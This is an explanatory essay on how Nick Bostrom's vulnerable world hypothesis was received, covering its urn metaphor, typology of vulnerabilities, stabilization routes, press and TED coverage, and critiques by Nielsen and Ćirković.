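# How the Vulnerable World Hypothesis Was Received in Scholarship and Policy

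## What does the vulnerable world hypothesis claim, and what does it recommend?

The vulnerable world hypothesis holds, roughly, that some attainable level of technology would almost certainly ruin civilization unless states first gained far greater powers to stop individuals from doing harm and to settle the gravest conflicts among themselves. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, named and defined the idea in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which he posted as a working paper in 2018 and published in the journal *Global Policy* in November 2019. A forum post about the working paper, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom*, quoted its definitions and conclusion. These match the journal text almost word for word, so people who reacted in 2018 and people who read the article later were arguing about the same hypothesis.

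Bostrom opens with an image. Human creativity, on this picture, is a matter of pulling balls out of a giant urn, each ball an idea, a discovery or an invention. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and the rest come in shades of gray, for mixed blessings and moderate harms. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents ...". He puts this down to luck rather than to careful policy. And people can take balls out of the urn but have no way to put them back. (Later in the paper he gives the balls textures and ties some of them together, to make the picture more realistic.)

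The hypothesis itself is more exact. If technological development continues, then humanity will at some point attain a set of capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless it "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". That last phrase is Bostrom's name for the way the world is now, and it has three features:

- Limited capacity for preventive policing. States lack the surveillance and the means of interception to make it virtually impossible for an individual or a small group to carry out an illegal act, even one that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly condemn.
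- Limited capacity for global governance. No reliable mechanism exists for solving coordination problems between states, least of all where vital security interests are at stake.
- Diverse motivations. A great many actors, people and states alike, pursue money, power, status or comfort, and some would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these last the "apocalyptic residual".

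Scholars of international relations already use "anarchy" to mean the lack of any authority above states. Bostrom's term also covers states' incomplete control over individuals. Even well-run states that try hard to prevent murder still have murders, and the worry is that they would also fail to stop every murderer if one person could kill a whole city.

Bostrom defines "devastation" as any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall of more than 50 per cent in world GDP that lasts more than a decade. With eight billion people alive, 15 per cent means 1.2 billion deaths. As a share of population, he notes, that is more than double the combined toll of the First World War, the Spanish flu and the Second World War. The Great Depression reduced world GDP by an estimated 15 per cent or less. He deliberately sets the threshold far short of extinction because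 he wants to know when the harm of carrying on as now would outweigh reasonable objections to drastic reform, and a billion deaths would be enough for that. He mentions a stronger version, the x-VWH, in which the default outcome is extinction or the permanent blighting of humanity's future, but leaves it aside, so showing that extinction is unlikely does not by itself refute the main hypothesis.

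### The "easy nukes" case

On 12 September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read in a newspaper that Lord Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, he went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery in the right arrangement had been enough to make one.

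Szilard would want to keep the discovery secret, but few of his colleagues would stop publishing unless he told them why, and telling them would spread the secret. Suppose he persuaded Einstein, they persuaded President Roosevelt, and the United States banned nuclear physics outside secure government facilities. The government could not explain the ban publicly. Doctoral students shut out of their field would guess at the reason, some would guess right, and some of those would talk. Spies would carry the secret abroad, where other physicists would have found it anyway.

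The alternative is to remove the ingredients. Civilization depends too heavily on metal to give it up. A government could ban glass and seize batteries, but shards would remain for a long time and people would hide supplies. Many cities would be destroyed by extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see what would happen. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic scenario, people end up abandoning cities and giving up glass and electricity, informers and police raids enforce the rules, and anyone caught with the materials is executed on the spot. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build a bomb any more, but the knowledge survives, so the danger returns once people relearn how to make sheet glass.

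The thought experiment, in which glass and a battery can set off a nuclear explosion, makes it very plausible that the institutions of the 1930s, or of today, could not have coped with such a discovery. In reality, the difficulty of producing fissile material protected everyone, and that difficulty is a fact of physics, not the result of anything people did. But the thought experiment cannot show that any undiscovered technology would be as destructive and as easy to make. Finding out whether anything in biology or weapons engineering comes close requires evidence from those fields.

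### Four types of vulnerability

"Easy nukes" illustrates what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, in which some technology is so destructive and so easy to use that, in the semi-anarchic default condition, the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. A technology that is harder to use can still create this vulnerability if it is more destructive. If anyone could build a portable thermonuclear weapon at the kitchen sink in an afternoon, the world would clearly be vulnerable. If it took five semi-skilled people a year to build one bulky device of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive. But if the same five people could spend that year making a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, the world would again be vulnerable, because one success anywhere would be enough to cause devastation.

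Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred from mass destruction, which in a world of eight billion comes to more than 8,000 people. They would not need to conspire to cause a catastrophe, because it would be enough for each of them, acting alone, to destroy one city.

Type-2 vulnerabilities arise from incentives, and the people who do the damage can be ordinary. In Type-2a, powerful actors have the ability to cause civilization-devastating harm and face incentives to use it. Bostrom's example is "safe first strike". During the Cold War, both superpowers came to hold nuclear forces that could survive an attack and retaliate, notably on submarines, and many strategists credit this with keeping crises stable. If submarines had been easy to track, warheads more fragile, and missile launches impossible to detect in time, whichever side struck first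 would have escaped relatively unharmed, or believed it would, and mutual fear could have turned any crisis into all-out war.

In a Type-2b vulnerability, no single actor can do much harm, but a great many have incentives to take some slightly damaging action, and the combined damage is devastating. The example is "worse global warming," in which the climate is several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases than it really is, and the planet is heading for a rise of 15 or 20 degrees Celsius instead of about 3. Nearly everyone has reasons of money and convenience to burn fuel, and each person who does contributes a little to the warming.

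Type-0 covers cases in which discovering a technology with a hidden risk leads by default to unintended devastation. In the "surprising strangelets" scenario, a high-energy physics experiment sets off a process that converts ordinary matter into strange matter and destroys the planet. Physicists have analysed this possibility and found the chance negligible. Bostrom replies that the analysis could contain a mistake, as the calculations for the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test did. Scientists calculated a yield of 6 megatons, but the actual yield was 15 because they had overlooked the contribution of one isotope of lithium.

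Bostrom counts a disaster as Type-0 only if it results from bad luck rather than a failure to coordinate, so the key actors would have gone ahead even if they had coordinated perfectly. Type-0 therefore fits awkwardly with the hypothesis, which concerns devastation that leaving the default condition would avert. In a pure Type-0 case, better policing and stronger treaties would not change the key actors' decision. They might help indirectly, for instance by holding other experimenters back while the careful ones check their calculations. Bostrom claims only that better policing and stronger treaties together would stabilize "most vulnerabilities".

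### Four routes to stabilization

To stabilize the world, in Bostrom's sense, is to change the default condition enough that a vulnerability does not end in catastrophe. He lists four possibilities:

1. Restrict technological development.
2. Ensure that the world no longer holds a large population of actors with the usual human range of motives.
3. Establish extremely effective preventive policing.
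4. Establish effective global governance.

The list follows from the definition of the hypothesis. Restricting technology keeps its "if" clause from being met, and each of the other routes removes one feature of the semi-anarchic default condition.

Bostrom expects little from a general halt to technology. He uses the word "technology" broadly to include scientific ideas, institutional designs and even ideologies, so a complete halt would mean ending almost all invention everywhere. He thinks this is unrealistic and, if it did succeed, would be harmful enough to be an existential catastrophe itself.

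Bostrom prefers restraint aimed at particular technologies. He would discourage research on laser isotope separation, which could make uranium enrichment cheaper and easier to hide. He also recommends differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Even if every possible invention will arrive some day, the order matters, since a vaccine is more useful if it arrives before the pathogen than after it. But if destruction keeps a permanent advantage over defence, this strategy can only postpone the danger.

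Changing people's motives is least effective against Type-1 vulnerabilities. Bostrom suggests that halving the apocalyptic residual might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows how many willing people a future black ball would need before it devastated civilization, but figures like these follow if each order of magnitude, starting from one, is equally likely. The risk from a residual of *R* people is then proportional to log *R*, and halving *R* removes a fraction log 2 / log *R* of it. That is 10 per cent for a residual of a thousand people, 5 per cent for a million, and just under 8 per cent for the 8,000 people of the one-in-a-million estimate. The result depends heavily on the assumption about orders of magnitude, which Bostrom offers as a reasonable way to represent ignorance.

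The prospects are hardly better against Type-2b. Bostrom considers an act that saves each person who does it some fraction of a year's income but devastates civilization if half of humanity does it. He guesses that a saving of less than 1 per cent might be enough to tempt half the world. Making people so much more altruistic that it took 2 per cent instead of 1 would prevent disaster only if the saving fell between those two figures. He is more hopeful about Type-2a, where the actors may be a handful of states. If two nuclear powers were as friendly as Finland and Sweden, they would have much less to fear from a safe first strike.

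The remaining options are policing and global governance. Protecting against Type-1 vulnerabilities would require states to watch their citizens closely enough to intercept anyone who begins to prepare an act of mass destruction. Bostrom illustrates how this might work with a vignette in which everyone wears a monitoring device. Domestic surveillance would not help against Type-2a vulnerabilities, because the states themselves are the danger. Those require a reliable way to solve the most serious coordination problems between states, through either institutions or one dominant power. Some vulnerabilities require both policing and global governance, because a single state that declined to police a pandemic weapon within its borders would put every other state at risk. Bostrom also argues for building the capacity early, because a dangerous discovery might leave only days or hours to react.

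The worry behind the hypothesis is much older than the paper. The wiki of the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, describes a speech by the philosopher Bertrand Russell to the House of Lords on 28 November 1945 as arguably an early expression of the hypothesis. In the speech, printed in the record of parliamentary debates, Hansard (1945), Russell asked whether a scientific society can continue to exist or must "inevitably bring itself to destruction". He was certain that atomic bombs would quickly become more destructive and cheaper, and he expected hydrogen bombs in time. He thought "paper prohibitions" were useless because no one could enforce them and a state that meant to fight would lose more by obeying than by cheating. He wanted a strong international body to be the sole holder of atomic energy, but he doubted that the United Nations of the day was strong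 enough.

That is a Type-2a problem with a global-governance answer. Russell's speech doesn't cover Type-1, since his bombs belong to states, and it gives no general definition that would apply to other technologies. According to the EA Forum entry, earlier versions of the hypothesis in general lacked such a definition. The entry cites the philosopher Toby Ord's explanation that early discussions focused on nuclear technology because nuclear power was then the only known technology that could cause a catastrophe on this scale. The disagreement between general and targeted solutions was already present in Russell's debate. Hansard reports that the next speaker, Viscount Maugham, doubted that anyone could guard against "all possible scientific inventions in the future" and asked for a partial remedy against the one bomb that already existed.

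### What Bostrom leaves open

Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question and does not argue that it is true, but he adds that it would be unreasonable, on the available evidence, "to be at all confident that VWH is false". He also denies that it implies doom, because a vulnerable world can still stabilize itself.

Bostrom also hedges his support for surveillance and global governance. His argument gives a pro tanto reason for them, meaning one that other reasons can outweigh, and its strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He briefly names the dangers: despots could use the same tools against rebellion, an intolerant majority could impose itself on every part of life, and a captured world government might never allow an alternative. He does not say whether the case for these measures outweighs the dangers.

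Bostrom makes these disclaimers explicitly and repeatedly, but the paper still leans toward stronger powers. He spends many pages on the case for them and writes that he will say "almost nothing about the potential downsides", which he says people already know. The list of policy implications on the first page includes the statement that a general capacity to deal with Type-1 black balls would need "a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". Read literally, this is a requirement for having that capacity, but a hurried reader could easily take it for a proposal.

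### Five things to take from the paper

The paper contains five elements that a reader can accept or reject separately: the urn image, the hypothesis, the typology, the targeted safeguards, and the general conclusion about surveillance and global governance. None of them follows from the one before, although the order in which the paper presents them makes it look that way.

Someone can find the urn a helpful picture of invention and still think it contains no black ball, since the metaphor doesn't specify the urn's contents. Someone can also accept the hypothesis on general grounds, such as the falling cost of destructive power, but think the four types are a poor way to classify the danger. Conversely, a nuclear strategist may find "safe first strike" a useful label for a real problem but think the hypothesis false, since classifying possible vulnerabilities doesn't commit anyone to the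 claim that any of them lies ahead.

The case for the targeted safeguards depends even less on the hypothesis. For biology, Bostrom's suggestions include background checks on staff in certain laboratories and a small number of closely monitored providers of synthetic DNA. Ordinary gray-ball dangers, such as an outbreak that kills thousands, could justify these measures even to a reader who doesn't know Bostrom's urn metaphor. A reader who accepts the typology might still judge a particular safeguard too weak or too expensive to adopt.

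The largest gap in the argument is the step from "the world may be vulnerable" to "build the capacity for worldwide surveillance and strong global governance". To take that step, a person must also believe that partial measures leave a large risk, that the new powers would work, and that they would not cause something as bad as what they prevent. Bostrom argues at length for the first belief and partly for the second, and leaves the third for others to weigh. Readers of the working paper objected to this step immediately. In the comments under *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom*, one person doubted that prevention requires "a global Orwellian state", because computer and phone manufacturing already passes through a few bottlenecks that a government could watch. Another thought the default condition was too stable for anyone to leave, and that Bostrom's alternative sounded like a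 catastrophe in itself, since its operators would soon enforce any social norm that could get 51 per cent support.

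## How did the press and public talks present the argument?

Journalists began covering the argument while the paper was still a draft, and some of the early coverage was careful. Piper (2018), in *How technological progress is making it likelier than ever that humans will destroy ourselves*, explained most of the argument to readers of the news site Vox on 19 November, including the urn, the hypothesis, easy nukes, differential technological development, and the case for surveillance and global governance, about which she had doubts. She emphasized Bostrom's view that the world may have survived its nuclear tests by luck rather than because anyone had assessed the risks thoroughly. Only the headline overstates the argument, since the hypothesis doesn't require the danger to be higher now than ever before.

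Nine days later Vanity Fair ran an article by Nick Bilton under the headline "The 'Black Ball' Hypothesis: Is Gene Editing More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons?" The headline uses the paper's urn metaphor and suggests that gene editing might be the black ball. Bostrom mentions synthetic biology as a field where a black ball could turn up, but he doesn't call any existing technology one. On 25 December Analytics India Magazine ran the headline "AI Doomsday Can Be Avoided If We Establish 'World Government'", which reflects only the paper's general conclusion, or half of it. The paper mentions AI only as a passing example, and a world government is one of several possible forms of global governance. The Financial Times also covered the paper, in an article that one EA Forum reader called very nuanced.

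Another reader on that forum worried about one scene, the "High-tech Panopticon". In it, Bostrom imagines that everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. Software interprets the feed as it arrives and sends anything suspicious to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" looks at the footage and can question the wearer or send a police unit or a drone. Bostrom estimates that if monitoring one person for a year cost about $140, monitoring everyone on Earth would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP. He thinks the benefits to ordinary law enforcement would plausibly make it a net saving.

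The reader could see that this was an extreme hypothetical, but expected the media to report it as a policy recommendation, especially since Bostrom went on to estimate costs and consider benefits. The reader suggested making the passage drier. Bostrom kept the scene but may have toned down the text around it, since the reader quoted a phrase about "preemptive assassination" and the journal version has "preemptive incarceration". A second reader, writing after the journal had published the paper and months after the headlines of April 2019, also worried that people would remember the scene, but felt a little reassured because they had seen only the Financial Times article.

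### April 2019

The first of them was *Oxford philosopher's newest hypothesis predicts the rise of super villains*, published by the technology site The Next Web on 16 April 2019. The article is more careful than its title suggests. Its writer quotes the definition of the hypothesis in full, sketches three of the vulnerabilities, and points out that Bostrom isn't endorsing the hypothesis as correct. The writer makes some slips, such as saying that most of the balls so far have been gray, when Bostrom says most have been white. More seriously, the writer lists the four routes to stabilization and then sums them up as a single programme: "stop Google", agree on morality, build a surveillance state and set up a one-world government. Bostrom expects little from the first two. The article also leaves out the targeted safeguards, so a reader would think that the only choice is between a black ball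 and a police state.

The next day Bostrom discussed the paper with Chris Anderson, the head of TED, at the TED conference in Vancouver. The full transcript on the subtitling site Amara, *How civilization could destroy itself*, covers all five parts of the paper. Bostrom begins with the urn because, he tells Anderson, "You like the urn metaphor". When Anderson defines a black ball as something that would inevitably destroy civilization, Bostrom adds the missing condition: unless we exit the semi-anarchic default condition. He goes through Types 1, 2a and 2b but leaves out Type-0. They spend a fair amount of time on the targeted safeguards, partly because Anderson dislikes the idea of a DNA printer in every home and school laboratory. Bostrom agrees, and suggests that laboratories might send digital designs to four or five places in the world and get the DNA back from them. That would create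 a few choke points, for use if it ever looked necessary.

Anderson also raises a good objection to easy nukes. If nuclear explosions were easy to set off, he suggests, the Earth would never have been stable enough for life to evolve. Bostrom replies that some things, such as a stack of ten blocks, are easy to make on purpose but hardly ever occur by chance. The reply works for a bomb that needs an unlikely arrangement of common materials, but not for a reaction that lightning could start. In a footnote to the paper, Bostrom concedes a similar point against "worse global warming". Carbon dioxide was at about 4,000 parts per million in the Cambrian period, roughly ten times today's level, so a climate as sensitive as that scenario assumes would probably have disrupted the evolution of complex life.

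When Anderson remarks that mass surveillance isn't a popular term, Bostrom points to a picture of the necklace and says that calling it a "freedom tag" would make it "go down better". The audience laughs. Bostrom adds that there are huge problems and risks, and when the talk moves on to global governance, he stresses the "huge downsides" of both surveillance and governance. He says he is only pointing out that these could turn out to be "the only ways you could survive a black ball". When Anderson concludes that carrying on at full speed is not an option, Bostrom disagrees. He thinks it is a tempting option and might work, but it would leave the world exposed.

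So anyone who listened to the end heard most of the caveats. The summary on TED's page for the video, Bostrom's *How civilization could destroy itself* (2019), is less careful. It begins "Humanity is on its way to creating a 'black ball'". When Anderson asked Bostrom almost that question on stage, Bostrom answered "It's hard to say". He said there might well be black balls in the urn, and also golden ones that protect against them, but he didn't know which would come out first.

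Headlines followed within days. On 19 April the technology site Futurism published an article titled "Professor: Total surveillance is the only way to save humanity". Business Insider reported that an Oxford philosopher believed "mass surveillance might be the only way to save humanity from doom". On 24 April The Organic Prepper, an emergency preparedness website, said that global government and surveillance "may be needed". On 27 April Cherwell, a student newspaper at Bostrom's university, used the headline "Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor".

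Bostrom's paper sets out arguments for and against these powers but "offers no judgment about the overall balance". Futurism's headline is wrong about that. The other headlines are harder to judge, because "the only way" is Bostrom's own phrase. He used nearly the same words on stage, and he ends the paper by writing that fundamental changes in policing or global governance "may be the only way to achieve a general ability" to stabilize civilization. But his claim applies only if the urn contains a black ball that partial measures can't handle. "Might" and "may" in a headline convey some uncertainty, but readers can't tell from them that Bostrom is unsure whether there is any black ball, or that he hasn't recommended these powers.

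One article shows how quickly everything in the paper except global governance and surveillance could be dropped. Brown, in *How to Protect Humanity From the Invention That Inadvertently Kills Us All*, reported on the TED conversation for the website Inverse on 18 April and opened with the urn. Four days later a member of a transhumanist mailing list passed the article on. BillK (2019), in *Total Surveillance may be necessary to save humanity*, quoted only Brown's paragraphs on global governance and the freedom tag, which Brown called "a chilling set of proposals", and left out the urn, the typology and the targeted safeguards. The quoted paragraphs also contain two mistakes. Brown makes the scheme sound cheaper by treating $140 as the price of fitting someone with a tag, when it is Bostrom's figure for a year of monitoring. He makes the threat sound worse by writing of a "species-ending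 event", although Bostrom's threshold is far below extinction.

Wired's article in May was calmer. *Technology That Could End Humanity* (2019), RealClearBooks' repost of it, begins with Thomas Malthus, who predicted in 1798 that population would outgrow the food supply. The famine he expected hasn't happened, but some of the farming techniques that prevented it also eroded soil and contributed to climate change, and the World Resources Institute predicts that producers will have to supply 56 per cent more calories by 2050. In Bostrom's terms, modern farming is a gray ball that somewhat resembles a Type-2b vulnerability, because the damage comes from many people acting sensibly. This example is a much less frightening introduction to the hypothesis than easy nukes, and much closer to how technology has caused trouble so far.

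Two later pieces were about dangerous technologies and did not mention surveillance in their headlines. Phil Torres published "Omniviolence Is Coming and the World Isn't Ready" in the science magazine Nautilus in October 2019. Bryan Walsh wrote "The dire lessons of the first nuclear bomb test" for the news site Axios in July 2020, on the seventy-fifth anniversary of the Trinity test, the first atomic explosion. Trinity is relevant to the paper's discussion of accidental devastation, which the TED conversation left out. Bostrom quotes a report that Robert Oppenheimer commissioned on whether a nuclear explosion could set off a runaway reaction in the atmosphere. The physicists thought it unreasonable to expect one but called further work "highly desirable".

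### The Aeon essay

On 12 February 2021, Bostrom himself presented the argument to general readers in *How vulnerable is the world?*, an essay written with van der Merwe for the online magazine Aeon. The essay follows the paper closely, often sentence by sentence, so the changes are easy to see.

| | Bostrom, journal paper | Bostrom and van der Merwe, essay |
|---|---|---|
| Black ball | Destroys its inventors "invariably or by default" | "Invariably" destroys them |
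| Hypothesis | Formal definition, with thresholds for devastation | Informal version, no thresholds |
| Typology | Types 0, 1, 2a and 2b | Types 1, 2a and 2b, without the labels |
| Surveillance scene | Costed at $140 per person per year | No price |
| Targeted safeguards | Laboratory vetting, customer checks, few DNA providers, differential technological development | Laboratory monitoring, licences, few DNA providers, verification powers for the Biological Weapons Convention |
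| General conclusion | A pro tanto reason for stronger powers, no overall judgment | No overall judgment |

The tone is gentler. "None of this seems very appealing," the two write of total surveillance and a global authority, and they describe jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter as a violation of civil rights. They leave out the price of the surveillance system and the claim that it might pay for itself, which were among the details the forum reader had expected to cause trouble. They still mention possible benefits, such as less crime and more trust between strangers.

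Some of the cuts make the argument less careful. The paper ties the strength of the argument to the probability of the hypothesis, but the essay doesn't, so its readers have to work out how far a mere possibility should move them. The essay also omits a limit Bostrom sets in the paper, where he argues only for a capacity to suppress acts that a very large supermajority strongly disapproves of, which rules out using the argument to defend surveillance in general. The paper ends with the only way to achieve "a general ability" to stabilize civilization, which the essay shortens to "the only way to stabilise our civilisation", bringing the sentence closer to the headlines of 2019.

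Interviews in which Bostrom looks back on how people read the paper are hard to find. The closest thing to a reply is an aside about the name "freedom tag" in his essay with van der Merwe. They write that the name's "Orwellian overtones" are "of course intentional", as a reminder of all the ways such a system could be used. In his TED talk, Bostrom had introduced the name as a joke about marketing.

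### What readers remembered

The forum reader was right about many of the headlines but partly wrong about the articles. Piper covered most of the paper, and The Next Web reported that Bostrom wasn't endorsing the hypothesis. *The dark side of scientific progress* (2023), a later article in the magazine of the Italian research foundation FBK, is also accurate. It explains all four types of vulnerability and states that Bostrom does not endorse surveillance or world government.

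Only a handful of remarks indicate whether people remembered the scene better than the argument. In a Hacker News discussion of Bostrom's paper in about 2022, one person who had read it years before recalled the panopticon as "his proposed solution" and said they liked it less every year. A later essay in Aeon, the magazine that had printed his disclaimer, contrasts Bostrom with the novelist Toni Morrison and describes him as pointing readers toward "a highly controlled surveillance world order". *The Ethics and Security Challenge of Gene Editing*, published in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs in June 2023, discusses the black ball and then attributes to Bostrom a claim about "our best bet", though he never ranks the options that way.

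These cases can't show how common the misreading is, since people who remembered the paper correctly had no reason to say so. The most telling case is an EA Forum critique by someone who knew the paper well. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* refers to "Bostrom's plan" as a supposed one-size-fits-all antidote. A commenter objected that Bostrom had also discussed the downsides. The author conceded the point and admitted to sloppy language, but noted that the post elsewhere correctly describes Bostrom's case as "pro-tanto".

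## Is an urn a good picture of invention?

Taking the urn literally means accepting that inventors can't see a ball's colour until they draw it, that the colour never changes, that no ball goes back, and that one hand does all the drawing, as though humanity were a single inventor who could decide to stop. Bostrom doesn't believe all of this. He warns in his first footnote that the metaphor "has important limitations", and he changes it when he discusses differential technological development.

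Bostrom's advice to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones makes no sense in the plain urn, because nothing distinguishes the balls before they are drawn. A funder could only draw faster, draw more slowly or stop. So Bostrom gives the balls textures that correlate with their colours, and an inventor who feels a ball gets a clue before pulling it out. He ties some balls together with strings or elastic bands, so that one ball drags others along. DNA synthesis machines, which he wants people to think twice about accelerating, are a good example. He makes the urn "highly tubular", since some technologies have to come before others and no society is likely to use both jet planes and flint axes. He also replaces the single hand with a throng of "scuffling prospectors" who are after gold, glory and citations.

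### What a warning is worth

A little arithmetic shows how much these changes matter. The numbers are illustrations, since nobody knows the real ones.

If each draw has a chance *p* of being black, the chance of at least one black ball in *n* draws is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1 in 10,000 and 10,000 draws, that comes to about 63 per cent. If the balls also have a texture that warns people off 80 per cent of the black ones, *p* falls to 1 in 50,000, and the chance over 10,000 draws falls to about 18 per cent.

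But that assumes everyone heeds the warnings. Suppose ten groups could each make a given discovery, and each has a 10 per cent chance of ignoring a given warning. The discovery is avoided only if all ten heed the warning, which happens about 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰). If 80 per cent of black balls carry a warning, the warnings now stop only 28 per cent of them, and the overall chance rises back to about 51 per cent.

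None of the ten groups has to be malicious or even especially careless. Bostrom notes in a footnote that, in general, when many actors can each take a step alone, the probability that at least one of them takes it approaches certainty as their number grows. He calls this the "unilateralist's curse" when the actors share goals and differ only in how they judge the evidence.

The calculation treats the ten decisions as independent. If the groups always reached the same decision, perhaps because they answered to one committee, the overall chance would be about 24 per cent. Most of the added risk from having more groups therefore comes from their deciding separately, and laboratories could coordinate more without a world government.

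Researchers sometimes defend risky work by saying that somebody else would do it anyway. Bostrom replies that their work must at least make the discovery happen sooner, or it would be a waste of money. Even a month's delay could be valuable if the technology is dangerous until a defence exists.

### Colours that change

Bostrom's amendments still give each technology a colour of its own, and this may be the urn's worst fault. Nielsen (2023), a researcher at the Astera Institute, points out in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that the danger of a technology depends on what surrounds it. Fire is much less dangerous in a town that has fire-retardant materials, a fire brigade and building laws. Whether a molecule or a microbe can start a pandemic depends partly on the immune systems of those exposed to it. Nielsen concludes that the hypothesis is really about whole collections of technologies,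 together with the choices people make about governing them.

Much of Bostrom's paper fits the urn less well than it fits the view that a technology's danger depends on its circumstances. He defines a black ball partly by what it does "by default", which depends on institutions, and he allows that a protective technology can close a vulnerability. He also suggests that the European inventions behind ocean travel and conquest were a black ball for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia. The same inventions made Europeans richer, so the ball's colour depended on which society was affected.

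The rule against putting balls back also needs a qualification, because people can stop using an invention even though they rarely unlearn it. Governments phased out chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerant gases that damage the ozone layer, under the Montreal Protocol, although chemists still know how to make them. The phase-out worked because the gases did their damage slowly and manufacturers could stop making them. A similar agreement would do little to stop a weapon that one person could build from instructions.

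### What a clean record shows

Bostrom explains the absence of black balls so far by saying "We have just been lucky". Ćirković replies in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, a comment written for *Global Policy*, that luck is notoriously hard to prove. The arithmetic partly supports both. If each draw had a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a black ball, a civilization would get through 10,000 draws without one only about once in 22,000 tries, so a clean record of that length would be strong evidence against odds that bad. If the chance were 1 in 10,000, the civilization would get through 37 per cent of the time. A clean record can't rule out those odds, which would still make a black ball likely over the next 10,000 draws.

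Our record of past draws is also hard to interpret, because if a black ball had killed everyone, nobody would be left to count them. If a thousand civilizations each made 10,000 draws, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fatal black ball each time, about 370 would survive, and every survivor would have a spotless record. Some philosophers infer that such a record is no evidence of safety, because survivors would see it whatever the odds. Others reply that safe worlds produce more survivors, so being alive is still some evidence of living in a safe world.

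The missing-observer problem is much smaller than it looks for Bostrom's main hypothesis, though. His threshold for devastation is the death of 15 per cent of humanity, and if an invention had killed that many people, the surviving 85 per cent would have known. The problem applies with full force only to the stronger version of the hypothesis, in which everyone dies.

A more serious weakness is that the next draws may be unlike the earlier ones. In a tubular urn, the record covers only the balls near the top. Nielsen gives another reason, extending Bostrom's point about the stack of blocks. He disputes the argument that Ice-9, an imaginary form of water that turns all ordinary water it touches into more of itself, must be impossible because it would otherwise have formed by now. He replies that water molecules can be arranged in so many ways that billions of years of chance have produced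 almost none of them, while someone who understood water well could go straight to the dangerous arrangement.

The pace of drawing may also change. *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation* (2019) describes a mathematical model in which people make new goods by combining old ones. The number of goods grows slowly for a long time and then explodes. In terms of the urn, drawing a ball adds new ones. If invention works like this, most of the draws are still to come, and anything that speeds up research, including AI, makes them happen sooner.

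Humanity may also have survived some bad gambles by luck. Bostrom cites an estimate, based on a dataset of near misses, that the superpowers had less than an even chance of avoiding nuclear war. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and one in two. But Bostrom also names two prominent security scholars, Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, who think the probability of nuclear war was always very low.

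The essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* calls the hypothesis "undecidable via statistical analysis" until someone draws a black ball or empties the urn. This is roughly right for the balls nobody has drawn, although the record limits how dangerous the earlier draws could have been. Nobody will ever empty the urn because, as Nielsen observes, most possible technologies will never be discovered. Any good argument about the remaining balls has to come from physics, biology or engineering.

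### Can anyone look into the urn?

Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, thinks that people can find out what is in there. In his view Bostrom treats invention as essentially random and then asks how to police the results. All three features of the semi-anarchic default condition matter only after a dangerous technology exists. Ćirković would start earlier, by identifying the black balls and deciding to "leave them safely in the urn". (He also proposes to shrink the apocalyptic residual by opposing totalitarianism, an idea that bears on surveillance.)

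For this he wants a "tech tree", a chart used in strategy games to show which inventions lead to which others. Researchers would map possible technologies, mark the risks on each branch and steer away from the worst. He argues that technology must always be mappable, because even an engineer's sudden insight has to be developed and tested, and each step builds on technologies that already exist or are within close reach. He points to exploratory engineering, the study of what known physics allows people to build eventually, and to methods that combine patent analysis, expert surveys and simulations. He admits that a comprehensive map is a long way off.

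His main illustration is a car that breaks down one morning. A modern car has tens of thousands of parts, and its owner has no idea which one has failed, so repair "in its general form" looks hopeless to the owner. The sensible response is to find a good mechanic, who knows roughly what the parts do and which of them tend to fail, rather than to buy a new car or demand that the manufacturer monitor every part continuously.

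The phrase about repair "in its general form" parodies Bostrom's remark that general technological relinquishment looks "exceedingly unpromising". But Bostrom was talking about halting all invention. He didn't say that ignorance made selective restraint impossible, and he goes on to recommend such restraint. Ćirković mentions Bostrom's page on balls with textures and strings only in a note, as a "mild deviation" from the urn. The deviation is more than mild, because if a ball's texture gives away its colour, somebody could put that ball on a map.

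A deeper problem with the analogy is that mechanics know which parts fail because they have seen thousands of cars break down, while nobody has seen a black ball. The first one might destroy civilization before anyone could learn from it.

Ćirković expects the objection that the space of technologies is too complex to map, and he answers with a list of famous mistakes. The philosopher Auguste Comte said that nobody would ever learn the chemical composition of the stars. Orville Wright said that no aircraft would fly from New York to Paris. John von Neumann thought in 1949 that computers were near their limits. These examples show that it is risky to call something impossible, but they also weaken the case for a map, because Wright and von Neumann were experts in their fields and would still have drawn it wrongly.

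Experts have been wrong about nuclear technology too. Rutherford was a leading nuclear physicist when he made his "moonshine" remark about atomic energy, and the scientists behind Castle Bravo misjudged their own bomb. But at least one person outside physics roughly foresaw the danger. Ćirković notes that H. G. Wells imagined nuclear war in a 1914 novel, nearly twenty years before Szilard's walk.

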